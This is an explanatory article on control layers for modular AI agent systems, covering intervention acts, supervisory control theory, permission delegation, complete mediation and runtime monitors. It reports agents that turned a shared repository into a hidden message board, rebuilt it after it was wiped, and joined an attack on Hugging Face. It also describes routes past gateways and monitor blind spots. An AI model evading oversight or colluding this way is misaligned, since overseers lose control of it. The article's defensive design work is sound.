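# Control layers in modular AI systems: how people monitor, halt and redirect individual components

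## What is a modular AI system, and what does a control layer add to it?

A modular AI system consists of components that people can start, stop and give permissions to separately. Many of these components are agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and use other software. Usually one component, the orchestrator, divides the task and delegates the parts to the others. A control layer is a part of the system, outside the components doing the work, that can permit, hold, halt or redirect what they do. Its purpose is to let a person stop one agent, or give it a different job, while the rest of the system keeps running.

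A language model by itself only produces text. To send an e-mail or change a database, it needs ordinary software around it, which engineers call a harness. *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide by Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists the parts of a harness as the loop, the tools, the management of context (the text the model receives at each step) and the guardrails.

The loop works through tool calls. The harness sends the model a task and a description of the available tools. The model returns text that names a tool and gives the details, such as an amount and an account number. The harness then runs the program behind that tool, adds the result to the context and prompts the model again, repeating this until the task ends. According to *Agent harnesses*, documentation from Modular, a company that makes software for running AI models, the harness executes approved actions, returns the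 results and determines whether to continue.

A control layer can act between a component's request and the resulting action. Ordinary code runs at that point, and engineers can write it to refuse the request, record it, or hold it until a person has looked at it. Intervening after the action is much less effective, because stopping the component does not undo external effects (changes outside the system), such as a sent e-mail or a completed payment.

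### A purchasing system

A company might buy its spare parts through a modular AI system. The trade outlet Fintech News Singapore lists updating databases, processing transactions and making payments among the tasks such systems perform. A maintenance manager asks for forty pump seals by the end of the month. A planner, the orchestrator in this system, splits the request among three agents. The supplier-research agent searches the web, emails suppliers for quotes and returns a shortlist. The records agent reads and updates the company's order ledger and its supplier database, which includes suppliers' bank details. The payment agent pays invoices from the company's account. The emails and transfers are external effects, as are the database entries, because other departments work from them.

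Who delegates to whom is easy to draw: the planner sits at the top and the three agents sit below it.

Observation is arranged differently. The finance department runs a monitor, a program that observes components and raises alerts. The monitor compares every payment with the ledger, so it reads output from the payment and records agents but not from the research agent. The IT department logs the research agent's web and e-mail traffic. The planner receives only the agents' short reports, such as "supplier found" or "invoice paid".

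The power to stop components is divided differently again. A finance officer can halt only the payment agent, while an IT operator can shut down any of the four components. The maintenance manager can cancel her own request, which stops the planner. The finance monitor cannot stop any component.

Suppose that a fraudster answers one of the research agent's e-mails under the name of a known supplier, with a plausible quote and a new account number. The research agent passes the quote on, the records agent overwrites the old number, and the payment agent prepares a transfer. The finance monitor compares the transfer with the ledger and raises no alert, because the ledger is already wrong. The maintenance manager knows this supplier and might find the quote odd, but she can only cancel the request, and a job that the planner has already handed over may carry on anyway. The finance officer could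 stop the payment but has no reason to. The fraud can succeed even though every part of the system works as its builders intended, because the person who might notice it has no power to stop the payment.

*A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) allows for such mismatches by classifying systems separately by control hierarchy, information flow and delegation of tasks. Moore notes that a system may have hierarchical authority while messages travel freely between its parts. His taxonomy is a proposal for comparing designs and includes no measurements, but the separation is useful in practice because an operator can learn very little about who would notice a fault or who could end it from a diagram of who delegates to whom.

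### What a person can do to a component

An intervention point is a place in the workflow where a person can approve, reject, change or stop something. An approval gate is the strictest kind, because it holds an action until a person decides on it. In its 2026 framework for AI agents, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends that organisations require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. In the purchasing system, the transfer would need approval, and perhaps so would the change of bank details that precedes it.

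Approval is one of several actions a person can take. The working definitions below distinguish these actions by what each leaves running, because that accounts for most of the practical differences between them.

| Act | What it does | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Releases one action from an approval gate | Everything, including the action |
| Reject | Refuses one action | The component, which may propose a similar action next |
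| Pause | Suspends a component and keeps its state, so that it can resume | The other components, some of which may be waiting for it |
| Halt | Ends a component's run | The other components, jobs it has already handed on, and external effects under way |
| Redirect | Changes a component's task or instructions | The component, with its existing permissions and the context of its old task |
| Revoke a permission | Withdraws access to a tool or a resource | The component, with its remaining tools |
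| Quarantine | Cuts a component off from the other components and from the outside world, and preserves it for inspection | Possibly the component itself, in isolation, and any component that has already used its output |

In the fraud case, a person can easily choose the wrong act. If the finance officer rejects the transfer, the false account number stays in the database and the next invoice will trigger another transfer to that account. Halting the research agent is too late because it has already passed the number on. Halting the payment agent helps only if the transfer has not reached the bank. The better response is probably to pause the payment agent, revoke the records agent's permission to change bank details, and correct the entry by hand. That takes at least two people with different powers, or one IT operator who understands purchasing.

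Pausing a component between two steps that belong together can also cause damage. If a records agent is paused after it enters an order but before it reserves the budget, the ledger will be inconsistent, and other components will keep reading it.

People can give a component only the commands it was built to accept, which designers can overlook. *Hierarchical Control*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a delivery robot with three layers of control. The top layer holds a list of places to visit, the middle layer steers towards the current target and around obstacles, and the bottom layer turns the wheels. The bottom layer accepts commands to go left, right or straight ahead, and the robot always moves at a constant speed. This simplification is harmless in a teaching example, but it means that no instruction from the top layer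 could stop the robot. The top layer would also get little information about problems below, because the only report it receives is whether the robot has arrived.

### Oversight and control

People often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reviewed writing on management and AI and found this confusion in both fields. They draw on management literature that defines control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight as watching over the activities of others without doing things directly. In their own scheme, control operates before or during a system's work and aims to prevent failures. Oversight comes afterwards, or belongs to policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to avoid the next one.

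They add that oversight can prevent a failure only when it comes with some means of control. A weekly report on unusual payments is oversight, while a gate that holds every transfer to a new account is control. An alert that reaches the finance officer within a minute is somewhere between the two, and its value depends entirely on whether he can stop the transfer in time.

The line between oversight and control is less clear than the definitions suggest. Manheim and Homewood class live monitoring by a person as "active oversight", although their general definition places oversight after the event or at the level of governance. They also concede that the label depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A factory line with a human inspector at the end may count as an automated process under oversight, or as a single system that includes the inspector. For a modular AI system, it is usually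 enough to ask whether the person or program can change what a component does before the external effect occurs.

A person in the loop approves each action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches the system run and steps in when something looks wrong. The two arrangements differ most when the person does nothing. If the finance officer is at lunch, a payment that needs his approval waits, but one that he only monitors goes out.

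Neither arrangement guarantees effective oversight. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person whose job is to approve a decision the computer has already made may supply only "a veneer of human oversight". A person who watches the system must understand it and be able to react before harm occurs, which rules out overseeing processes as fast as fuel injection in a car engine. Manheim and Homewood are also sceptical about live oversight of code that language models write for complex software, since even the developers of such software often do not understand what a change will do. Both arrangements become harder as the number of components grows, because human attention is limited.

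### Where the ideas come from

Engineers had to command partly autonomous machines long before language models existed. In *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) considered mechanical arms that would work on the moon under command from Earth. The signal delay makes direct steering clumsy because the operator reacts to an old picture and the correction takes more time to arrive. Under supervisory control, the operator instead gives the remote machine a short task that it can complete using its own sensors, then waits for the result.

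Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the term "supervisory control" to an analogy with managing staff. A supervisor gives general directives, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The report describes the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning. Sheridan, in *Automation*, later added diagnosis between monitoring and intervening, which seems right for the fraud case, where the hard part is working out which agent introduced the error. Intervening, in the 1984 report, means breaking into the automatic loop to stop one task and start another, to handle an emergency by hand, or to do maintenance. One supervisor with one computer could serve many low-level controllers. The report also notes that activity at one level of a hierarchy tends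 to be hidden from other levels. This is efficient in normal operation but makes it very difficult to assess the state of the system when something goes wrong.

Over roughly the same period, James Albus and his colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Real-time Control System (RCS), a general design for machines with many layers of control. According to *A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Systems Design* (Albus, 1994), the first version ran a robot arm with a camera in the mid-1970s, and later versions controlled workstations in an experimental factory and were used in designs for undersea vehicles and a space-station robot.

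Commands in RCS flow down and reports flow up. In the factory example, the top level schedules work over days, and each level below breaks the first step or two of the plan above it into finer steps over a shorter period. At the bottom, the controller for a single motor plans 30 milliseconds ahead and issues a command every 3 milliseconds. All levels plan at the same time. In *The NIST Real-Time Control System (RCS)*, Albus writes that the modules that issue commands form a tree, whereas the paths for sensory data "form a graph, not a tree". One sensor may supply data to several branches, much as the company's ledger supplies data to both the payment agent and the finance monitor.

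RCS also gives operators an interface to each module in each node of the hierarchy, with commands that include pause and emergency stop. Each task has a written description, called a task frame, which lists the conditions that should interrupt the task and an emergency procedure for each condition. When a step fails, the module immediately switches to a prepared emergency step while its planner works out a recovery. Albus cautioned that the architecture was a framework for stating such problems and that many of them remained unsolved.

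### What language models change

An RCS module accepts only the commands named in its library of task frames, so its designers can list every possible command and attach emergency procedures to each. No such list exists for an agent built on a language model, because it takes instructions in natural language. "Find a reliable supplier quickly" is a valid instruction to the research agent, though nobody has specified what should interrupt that task. A supplier's e-mail also enters the model's context as text, just as the planner's instruction does, and nothing in the form of the text forces the model to treat the e-mail as data and the instruction as a command.

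Planning at run time is not entirely new. RCS modules could compute plans as they ran, and the branching of the control tree could change from one task to the next, but the task frame specified those changes. When a language model does the planning, the steps and their order may not exist until the request arrives, so an engineer cannot place an approval gate at step four of a purchase in advance. The engineer has to attach the gate to a type of action, such as any transfer above a certain sum, wherever it occurs in the plan.

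Components may also create other components. *Agent Harness Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) lists subagents among the ordinary parts of a harness, along with sandboxes and recovery paths. If the research agent has a tool for starting subagents, it may start one for each of twelve suppliers, and the system then has sixteen components where the IT department's diagram shows four. An operator who halts the research agent needs to know whether the twelve subagents stop with it. Someone must also decide beforehand what the subagents may do, and the usual principle is that a subagent should have no more permissions than the agent that started it. An RCS operator could look up every node in advance, but here the control layer has to keep its own list of components and update it each time an agent starts another.

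## How is control built into a hierarchy of components?

A control layer can enforce only some rules, however good its software is. The purchasing company can refuse to send a transfer to its bank, but it cannot stop the bank from completing a transfer that has already arrived. In the 1980s control engineers developed a precise test for which rules are enforceable, which also shows where in a workflow a control must be placed. To implement such controls, current agent systems provide rules for passing permission from one component to the next and software that checks each action against those rules.

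### What a supervisor can prevent

In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham (1989) study systems that change through distinct events, such as the arrival of a message or the breakdown of a machine. The simplest version of their theory ignores clock times, so a run of the system is a string of event names in order. The set L contains every string that is physically possible.

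A supervisor observes these events and can disable some of them, called controllable events, before they happen. Starting a machine is controllable, for example, because its user decides whether to start it, but a breakdown is uncontrollable. In the basic theory, the supervisor can prevent controllable events but cannot cause any event.

The designer then writes a specification K, the set of acceptable strings. Every beginning of an acceptable string also belongs to K. The specification is enforceable if

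KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K

where Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events and KΣᵤ contains every acceptable string with one uncontrollable event added at the end. In words, if the system has behaved acceptably so far and something uncontrollable happens next, the result must still be acceptable. *Learning-based Formal Synthesis of Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (2017) gives the result as an equivalence: for a non-empty K, a supervisor that produces exactly K exists if and only if this condition holds. According to *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (2016), the intuition is that nothing can "push" the system out of K. A rule that a machine must never break down fails the test if the machine can break down while running.

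For example, a payment by the payment agent involves three events: a person verifies the supplier's account number by telephone, the agent submits the transfer, and the bank settles it. The supervisor can disable submission but not settlement. The company requires that someone verify the account before the transfer settles. Each event happens once and settlement must follow submission, so there are three possible orders.

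| Order of events | Acceptable under the rule? | Can the supervisor safely allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Verify, submit, settle | Yes | Yes |
| Submit, verify, settle | Yes | No, because the bank may settle before anyone verifies |
| Submit, settle, verify | No | No |

The rule fails the test. Nothing unacceptable has happened yet after an unverified submission, but the bank can settle at any moment and nobody in the company can prevent it from doing so.

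When a specification can't be enforced as written, the designer can use its largest enforceable part. A largest part always exists, though it may be empty, because combining two enforceable parts gives another enforceable part. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) describes an algorithm that finds it in time polynomial in the number of states. In the example, the algorithm removes "submit" as a first move, along with everything that could follow it, leaving only the order verify, submit, settle. The supervisor therefore enforces the rule about settlement by disabling "submit" until it has observed "verify".

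As a result, the company can no longer submit a transfer and verify the account while the bank is processing it, although doing so would often be harmless and quicker. No supervisor could allow this order without sometimes letting an unverified payment settle. To allow it safely, the company would need a new power, such as a recall that always reaches the bank before settlement. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) covers supervisors that can force events as well as disable them, and proves that a largest enforceable part exists for them too.

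Some rules have no enforceable part. For example, the company cannot enforce "No fraudulent quote may arrive", because a fraudster can write at any time and the company cannot disable his e-mail. The company can only control what happens after a quote arrives.

When a supervisor has incomplete information, a specification must be observable as well as controllable, as *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) explains. This means that if two histories look the same to the supervisor, the same decision must be right for both. A genuine change of bank details and a fraudulent one may look identical in the ledger, so a supervisor that reads only the ledger must block both or allow both. The telephone check adds an event that distinguishes them. Wonham and colleagues point out that two observable specifications can combine into one that is not observable, which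 cannot happen with controllability. There may then be no single best supervisor, only several that each permit something the others forbid.

This approach requires a list of events, but it can still work for agents that plan as they go, because the list only has to cover what crosses the boundary between the agent and the outside world. The harness lists every tool the agent can call, so a designer can assume that the agent may make any available call at any time, and then work out which calls to disable and when. The resulting guarantee holds however the model behaves, but it depends on how finely the list divides events. For example, "send e-mail" is one event whether the message asks for a quote or gives away a password.

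### Supervisors that block one another

Few companies would have a single supervisor for everything. Finance, IT and purchasing each have their own rules, which can be enforced separately but can stop all work when combined.

Suppose finance disables "submit" until the records agent has reserved the budget. The accounts team wants every reservation tied to a real payment, so it disables "reserve" until the ledger contains a payment reference, which only "submit" creates. Purchases go through under either rule alone, but with both in force neither event can ever occur. Nothing forbidden has happened, and both teams' logs will show a supervisor that works correctly.

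Ramadge and Wonham call a system nonblocking if every sequence of events it can produce can still be extended to complete a task. Two supervisors can each keep the system nonblocking when run alone but block it when run together. The result is a deadlock, as here, or a livelock, in which events continue but the task never finishes. A livelock is probably harder to notice in an agent system, because the agents still appear to be working.

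Ruling out such conflicts in advance generally requires a model of the whole system, and these models grow very quickly as components are added. In an example from Wonham and colleagues, ten machines with five states each have about ten million combined states. The sixteen components of the purchasing system, at five states each, would have about 150 billion. Hill, Tilbury and Lafortune propose reducing the work by using simplified models, with coordinating filters to resolve conflicts between separate supervisors. Komenda and Masopust, in *Supervisory Control of Modular Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation*, look for conditions under which local supervisors together do as well as a global one. A company with no formal model can at least list in one place all the rules that hold components back, and alert a person when a hold lasts too long.

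### Commands from a higher level

Hierarchies add another difficulty because the person or program at the top works with a simplified picture, as the planner does with its reports of "invoice paid". The components below may be unable to carry out a command that makes sense in this picture.

Zhong and Wonham (1990), in *On the consistency of hierarchical supervision in discrete-event systems*, model a two-level hierarchy in which an operator controls the detailed system and a manager controls an abstract version of it. The manager receives information from the level below and sends commands back down. The manager's control is virtual, since every command takes effect through the operator. The hierarchy is consistent if the operator can produce the behaviour that the manager specifies.

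Suppose the planner receives an instruction to prevent all payments for a week. The payment agent's supervisor can block ordinary transfers by disabling "submit". But one supplier collects its money by direct debit, which involves no event that the company can disable. The planner uses the same event, "invoice paid", for both kinds of payment, so it can prevent that event only when the payment is an ordinary transfer.

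To avoid this, each high-level event has to be clearly preventable or clearly not. Either every low-level path that leads to it from the previous report contains an event that the operator can disable, or none does. Zamani Fekri and Hashtrudi-Zad, in *Hierarchical Robust Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, call this property output-control-consistency and also use a strict form, which deals with high-level events that the operator can only block together. For instance, if the payment agent sends two suppliers' transfers in one batch, the planner cannot stop one without stopping the other. *Hierarchical control of discrete-event systems* (Wong and Wonham, 1996) states the more general requirement that the simplification preserve the structure of what is controllable.

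The remedy is to give the planner separate reports for transfers and direct debits. Wonham and colleagues warn that this extra detail enlarges the high-level model, which could become bigger than the low-level one. Without it, the lower level is generally more restricted than the manager expected, as when a whole batch is held back because of one supplier. The same check applies to any dashboard with a "stop payments" button. Someone has to trace every path by which money leaves the company and confirm that the button blocks an event on each.

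### Passing permission down the tree

The agent systems described below do not compute supervisors from a model. They start from permissions and narrow them at each delegation.

Zhan, Zhang and Haddadi (2026), in *Poster*, presented an early version of EdgeCitadel, open-source software for running agents across several computers. In this version, agents delegated to each other directly through a shared message server, while a separate program recorded the traffic and showed it on a dashboard. Because messages did not pass through this program, it could crash without disturbing the agents, but it also could not hold back a message between them. The system had simple built-in limits: a chain of at most five delegations, a 90-second timeout, at most five outstanding requests, and a check for tasks that bounced back to their sender.

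The later version adds a proper authority tree, a record of which component delegated to which. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, give its central rule, in which p is the parent's run and c the child's:

Scope(c) ⊆ Grant(agent(c)) ∩ Scope(p)

The grant is what an administrator allows that agent to do in general, and the scope is what it may do in this task. Each permission names a type of effect and a target, such as a transfer to a certain supplier. Suppose the payment agent's grant covers transfers to all registered suppliers, while the planner's scope for this request covers transfers to two of them and e-mails to anyone. The payment agent can then pay at most those two suppliers. It cannot send e-mails, because its own grant does not include them.

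The rule also stops a fraudster who takes over the research agent from using it to request a transfer through the payment agent. The payment agent would run that task as a child of the research agent, whose scope doesn't include transfers. The original fraud still works, however, because every agent involved in it stays within its permissions.

A component can pass on only the permissions within its own scope, so the planner's scope has to include everything that any agent below it will need. This gives the planner the broadest authority in the system, so a fault there has the widest reach.

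Over a long chain, the bound tightens at each step. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) expresses it as the intersection of the scopes on every link from the top, and treats this narrowing as established practice. The paper focuses on the problem that the bound is only a maximum, so a valid credential may permit more than should be allowed in the system's current state.

Money and time need separate treatment. If the planner may spend €5,000 and starts twelve subagents, each with the same limit, no subagent has more permission than its parent, but together they can spend €60,000. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore limits a child's budget to what remains of its parent's, so the control layer has to deduct each allotment as it makes it. A child's permission must also expire no later than its parent's. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists further restrictions, including a maximum depth of delegation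 and delegations that several people or systems must authorise together, which would suit changes to suppliers' bank details.

The subset rule allows a parent to pass on all of its permissions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that a child should receive only what its subtask requires, which can be as narrow as read-only access to particular rows of a table. Roles fixed in advance cannot achieve this if a parent invents subtasks as it goes, so *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) has the system check each requested permission against the needs of the task. This check is harder than computing an intersection of permissions, because it requires judging, for example, whether a subagent comparing quotes needs to see bank details. A language model can judge this badly, but the subset rule still prevents the subagent from receiving permissions its parent lacks.

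### Daemons, credentials and switches

A permission rule does nothing until some piece of software refuses an action. In EdgeCitadel this is the site daemon, a background program with special privileges that runs on each host computer. Zhan and colleagues tested the system mainly on smart-home devices and simulated workflows, but in the purchasing system a payment would go like this:

1. The planner asks the daemon on its own host to start a payment task.
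2. The daemon compares the request with the permitted scope and refuses anything outside it.
3. In a single database transaction, the daemon records the delegation and queues the task, so that no task can start without a record.
4. The payment agent reads the invoice and exchanges messages with other agents through its local daemon, which records what it read.
5. The agent requests the transfer. A gateway in the daemon checks the permission again, writes the transfer into its journal, and only then contacts the bank.
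6. If the task exceeds its time limit or quota, the daemon terminates it.

The second check, in step five, matters because permissions can change while the agent works. For example, the finance officer might revoke the permission for a transfer just after the gateway approves it, and the transfer would then go out under the old approval. EdgeCitadel prevents this with a lock that both the gateway and any incoming control command must acquire. If the revocation gets the lock first, the gateway refuses the transfer; otherwise, the transfer goes out and the revocation applies from the next one onwards.

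Agents never hold the credentials for the message server or the devices. The payment agent, for example, has no bank key to use from another program, leak in an e-mail or pass to a subagent. It can only send requests to the daemon, so the operator does not have to rely on the agent's report of what it did. Third-party coding assistants and command-line tools connect through adapters and are subject to the same checks.

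The daemon has six switches. Three are holds, which an operator or a control program can lift, and three are permanent revocations.

| Switch | Lasting? | Possible use in the purchasing system |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a task | Reversible | Suspend one run of the research agent |
| Hold a task's outputs | Reversible | Let the payment agent keep working while its requests wait for release |
| Hold an event | Reversible | Keep back one queued message, or one transfer scheduled for tomorrow |
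| Revoke a grant | Permanent | Withdraw one task's permission to make transfers |
| Revoke admission | Permanent | Make the supplier database refuse anything from the records agent |
| Revoke a credential | Permanent | Invalidate the credential under which a component acts |

Separate switches let the finance officer block transfers without stopping the payment agent's messages, so the agent might still be able to report which invoice it was processing. Permanent switches require more care because a wrongly revoked task has to start again with a new permission.

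EdgeCitadel cannot stop a whole branch of the tree at once, so to stop the research agent and its twelve subagents, the control layer has to act on each one. The control program in *DelegateGuard* (2026) instead keeps a table of permissions with the parent of each, and revoking one permission also revokes all those that descend from it. The operator does not need to know how many subagents exist, but any that were doing useful work lose their permissions too. Revocation also does not end a run, so a subagent with no permissions can keep calling its language model and running up costs until something halts it.

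### Tool filtering in Mozi

A simpler kind of control fixes each component's tools in advance. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a drug discovery system whose supervisor agent plans the work and passes steps to specialised workers. A research worker searches the literature and databases, while a computation worker runs computationally intensive simulations of how molecules bind to proteins.

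Developers often assign such roles in the prompt, for example by telling the research worker not to run simulations. The model usually complies, but a confusing task or a malicious web page can lead it to try anyway. Mozi uses what Cao and colleagues call hard-coded tool filtering. In strict mode, which they use in production, ordinary code limits each worker's list of tools according to its role. This removes the worker's means of making a forbidden call, provided the harness also rejects calls to tools missing from the list, because a model can produce the name of a tool that nobody offered it.

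Mozi also has a permissive mode for debugging, which gives every worker all the tools. The limits on each worker's tools therefore depend on one setting. A company that copies the design should decide who may change that setting and make sure that no worker can.

The experiments provide little evidence about the filter itself. With the larger of two language models, Mozi answered 33 of 54 classification tasks correctly, while Biomni, an earlier biomedical agent, answered 20. With the smaller model, Mozi answered 25 and Biomni 23. But the two systems differ in many ways, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the scores reflect the model's scientific knowledge as well as the quality of its tools and coordination. The case for filtering is a logical one, since a worker cannot start a simulation through an interface it does not have.

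Filtering still allows many errors within a role. The computation worker had great difficulty choosing among large numbers of tools, sometimes repeated a failing call in a loop, and invented parameters when it ran on open-source models. These errors are hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's abstract that Mozi can "completely mitigate error accumulation". Filtering by role is also coarser than EdgeCitadel's scopes. It would give the payment agent the transfer tool for every task, while a scope can limit the agent's transfers to two suppliers for one afternoon.

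### Complete mediation

Permission rules, daemons and filters all depend on complete mediation, which means that every external effect must pass through the control layer. Zhan and colleagues take the principle from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper on protecting information in computer systems. In Ramadge and Wonham's terms, a route around the control layer turns a controllable event into an uncontrollable one. If the payment agent can reach the bank some other way, disabling "submit" at the gateway no longer prevents submission, and every guarantee that relies on that block fails.

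Designers have to find every route by which a component can cause an effect, because a gateway on the obvious route leaves the others unchecked. The control layer has to check each action when it happens, not just when the task begins. Components must not hold credentials that work outside the control layer, and they must not be able to change the control layer or its policies.

General-purpose tools are a common reason this fails. An agent with a command line can write its own program to contact the bank, and an agent that may open any web page can send out confidential data in the address it requests. Some systems have several paths by design. In *Nexus* (2026), a connection to a user's computer can bypass the gateway that routes agents' service traffic, so a rule placed only at that gateway would not cover a file change made over that connection. Popular agent frameworks can also have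 gaps in their built-in controls. Zhan and colleagues surveyed seven frameworks and protocols and found that the tool-input check in OpenAI's Agents SDK covers only one class of tools, and that some errors in CrewAI's checking code let the action proceed.

Shared resources are harder to control because each use of them may be legitimate. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they turned a shared repository of software packages into a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but Zhan and colleagues report that newly started agents had built another board within two days. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages there, and some 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. The agents had valid credentials for the repository, but nobody had treated it as a channel between them. Mediating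 external effects is therefore not enough if components can also influence one another through a shared file, cache or database.

The control layer also has to run outside the components it governs. If a check runs in the same process as the agent, code that the agent executes may be able to alter or skip it, and a crash can stop both. The frameworks in the survey run their checks outside the agent, before external effects occur. EdgeCitadel's daemon is a separate program with higher privileges. *Nexus* separates the place where the model runs from the device where its actions take effect, and each request carries a credential valid only for that run. A user's computer can then let an agent read a folder but not write to it. DelegateGuard treats the model's output as advice and leaves the decision to the monitor.

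Some physical evidence suggests that mediation can be complete in a small system. Zhan and colleagues ran 161 trials in which agents prepared meeting rooms, then compared the recorded history of the lamps with the gateway's journal. All 1,870 lamp changes matched an entry, and none of the 704 commands the gateway held back switched a lamp. They made this comparison after the fact, and it differed from the form they had registered beforehand. There are also far fewer routes to a lamp than to a bank account or the open web.

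The tests also did not include agents that try to evade the control layer. Zhan and colleagues assume that the daemons, the message server, the coordinator, the gateway and the operating system are all trustworthy. The daemon alone has about 19,000 lines of code, and an error in the wrong place could open the kind of route that mediation is supposed to close.

### The cost of central control

If every action passes through the control layer, a failure in that layer affects the whole system. In the early version of EdgeCitadel, the agents could keep running if the recording program failed, but they all depended on one message server. The later version has much more that can fail. Its daemons enforce permissions locally on each host, and a central coordinator combines their journals so that it can trace a bad output through other agents and isolate what that output has reached.

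The extra checking slows the hand-off of tasks between agents. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, a hand-off took between 165 and 836 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 50 milliseconds in a system based on Google's Agent2Agent protocol. This was well over the limit they had set in advance. Whole workflows, however, took at most 8.5 per cent more or less time than in the other system, because the agents' own work took far longer than the hand-offs. The delay is irrelevant for purchasing, but it would matter in a system whose components exchange many small messages.

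Overload was a more serious problem. In a test with 63 agents, the coordinator could not keep up with the incoming journals, and at the largest setting they arrived between 52 and 91 seconds late. It still made most decisions in about half a second, but on old information. None of the 22 runs reached confirmed containment, and in 21 of them at least one faulty effect got through after the alert. A simulation had predicted that every run with 32 sites would stay clean, because it assumed the coordinator saw each journal entry immediately. Zhan and colleagues put the practical limit of this prototype at roughly ten agents on three hosts.

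When the coordinator failed, it marked the affected incidents as undecided, and it released no holds during the runs. The hosts also have a safeguard. Each daemon works under a lease, and if it loses contact for too long, it holds back new and pending effects, which engineers call failing closed. This protects the company's money but stops its payments during long network outages. A payment can usually wait, but an agent that controls a server room's cooling may do more harm by stopping, so designers have to choose the default separately for each type of effect.

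For larger systems, Zhan and colleagues suggest dividing the coordinator's work among several machines. This would relieve the bottleneck. If the machines only share the reading of journals, little else changes. But if each also decides for itself which components to hold, they become separate supervisors, and two of them can each hold a component that the other is waiting for.

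## How do monitors detect that a component needs intervention?

Permission rules cannot stop the purchasing fraud because every agent complies with them. A monitor has to detect that something is wrong early enough for a person to act on the alert.

Some checking has to happen while the system runs, because checking the finished work and testing before deployment are not enough. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that a correct-looking output can hide an unsafe sequence of actions, and that an early mistake about a patient's identity can affect everything an agent does afterwards. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every possible sequence of actions before deployment, because agents work without step-by-step instructions, and that thorough tests of long tasks cost more than most organisations can afford.

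### Actions, trajectories and traffic

A monitor can examine one action, one component's trajectory, or the outputs that components pass to each other. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) represents a single step as y = a(C), where C is the agent's current context, a is the action and y is the output. The agent updates its context with the output before the next step. A trajectory is the full sequence of steps in a task. When agents work together, one agent's output also enters another agent's context.

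An action monitor checks a tool call before the harness runs it. It has the exact details of the call, and this is the last point at which a refusal can prevent the external effect. In the purchasing system, it could compare a transfer with a spending limit or look up the account number in a list of known fraudulent accounts. These checks use little enough compute to run on every call. However, an action monitor cannot distinguish a genuine change of bank details from a fraudulent one.

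Other problems appear only over many steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes contamination, in which a component keeps and reuses a wrong result, from drift, in which it moves away from an explicit goal, plan or policy. In a cascade, one error influences several later events. Repeating an action can also increase the risk of harm. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of causing harm, an action monitor that judges attempts separately would pass them all, but a thousand independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of causing harm at least once.

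A monitor that reads the traffic among components can detect problems that no single trajectory reveals. In the fraud, the suspicious e-mail appears only in the research agent's trajectory and the transfer only in the payment agent's. A monitor that reads both can see that the account number arrived two hours ago from an unfamiliar address. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes errors inside one agent, such as corrupted memory, from errors that affect several, such as competition for resources or failed coordination. When two agents are waiting for each other, each appears to be waiting normally if viewed alone. A check of one agent's uploads could also easily miss the message board that OpenAI's agents built in July 2026, because it was a pattern across agents.

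*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends a central monitor that enforces system-wide budgets, looks for conflicts and applies stop conditions. The survey warns that such a monitor can reduce parallel work and create a single point of failure. A central monitor may also fall behind, as EdgeCitadel's coordinator did under heavy load, so system-level monitoring can't replace the check on each action.

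### Rules and models as monitors

Some monitors use fixed rules. The monitor in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) runs after a programming agent chooses an action but before the action is carried out. It provisionally adds the action to a graph of the trajectory, in which each node is a distinct action and the edges show the order. A second representation groups the actions into problem-solving phases. Ordinary algorithms then check both representations for drift, so the same trajectory always gets the same result.

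*Cadence* (2026) describes how LivePlan, a rule-based monitor of this kind, detects loops and skipped phases. In severe cases, LivePlan blocks the proposed action and asks a language model to write guidance for the agent. Pattern matching is fast and precise, but it only finds kinds of misbehaviour that someone has described in advance. Each agent also has its own set of actions, so engineers have to adjust the rules by hand for every new agent.

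A language model can instead read an agent's trajectory as text, which works across different agents. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of such monitors, instructs the model to look for concerning elements in a planned sequence of steps, even when each step seems reasonable. The model returns a suspicion score from 0 to 100, where 50 means complete uncertainty.

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a monitor as a model and its prompt, so a new prompt makes a new monitor even if the model stays the same. These monitors read the user's queries, the tool calls and the tool outputs, but not the agent's internal reasoning, and give a score from 1 to 10. If the model refuses to answer or gives no valid score, the experiment records a 5. This is reasonable for research, but a working system with an alert threshold of 7 would raise no alert when a monitor failed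 to give a valid score, just as if it had found nothing alarming.

Reading long trajectories with a language model takes a lot of compute, so these monitors usually run at fixed intervals. If one runs after every tenth step, a transfer sent at step 11 is not inspected until step 20. It is probably sensible to run simple rules on every action, and the model both at intervals and before any irreversible action.

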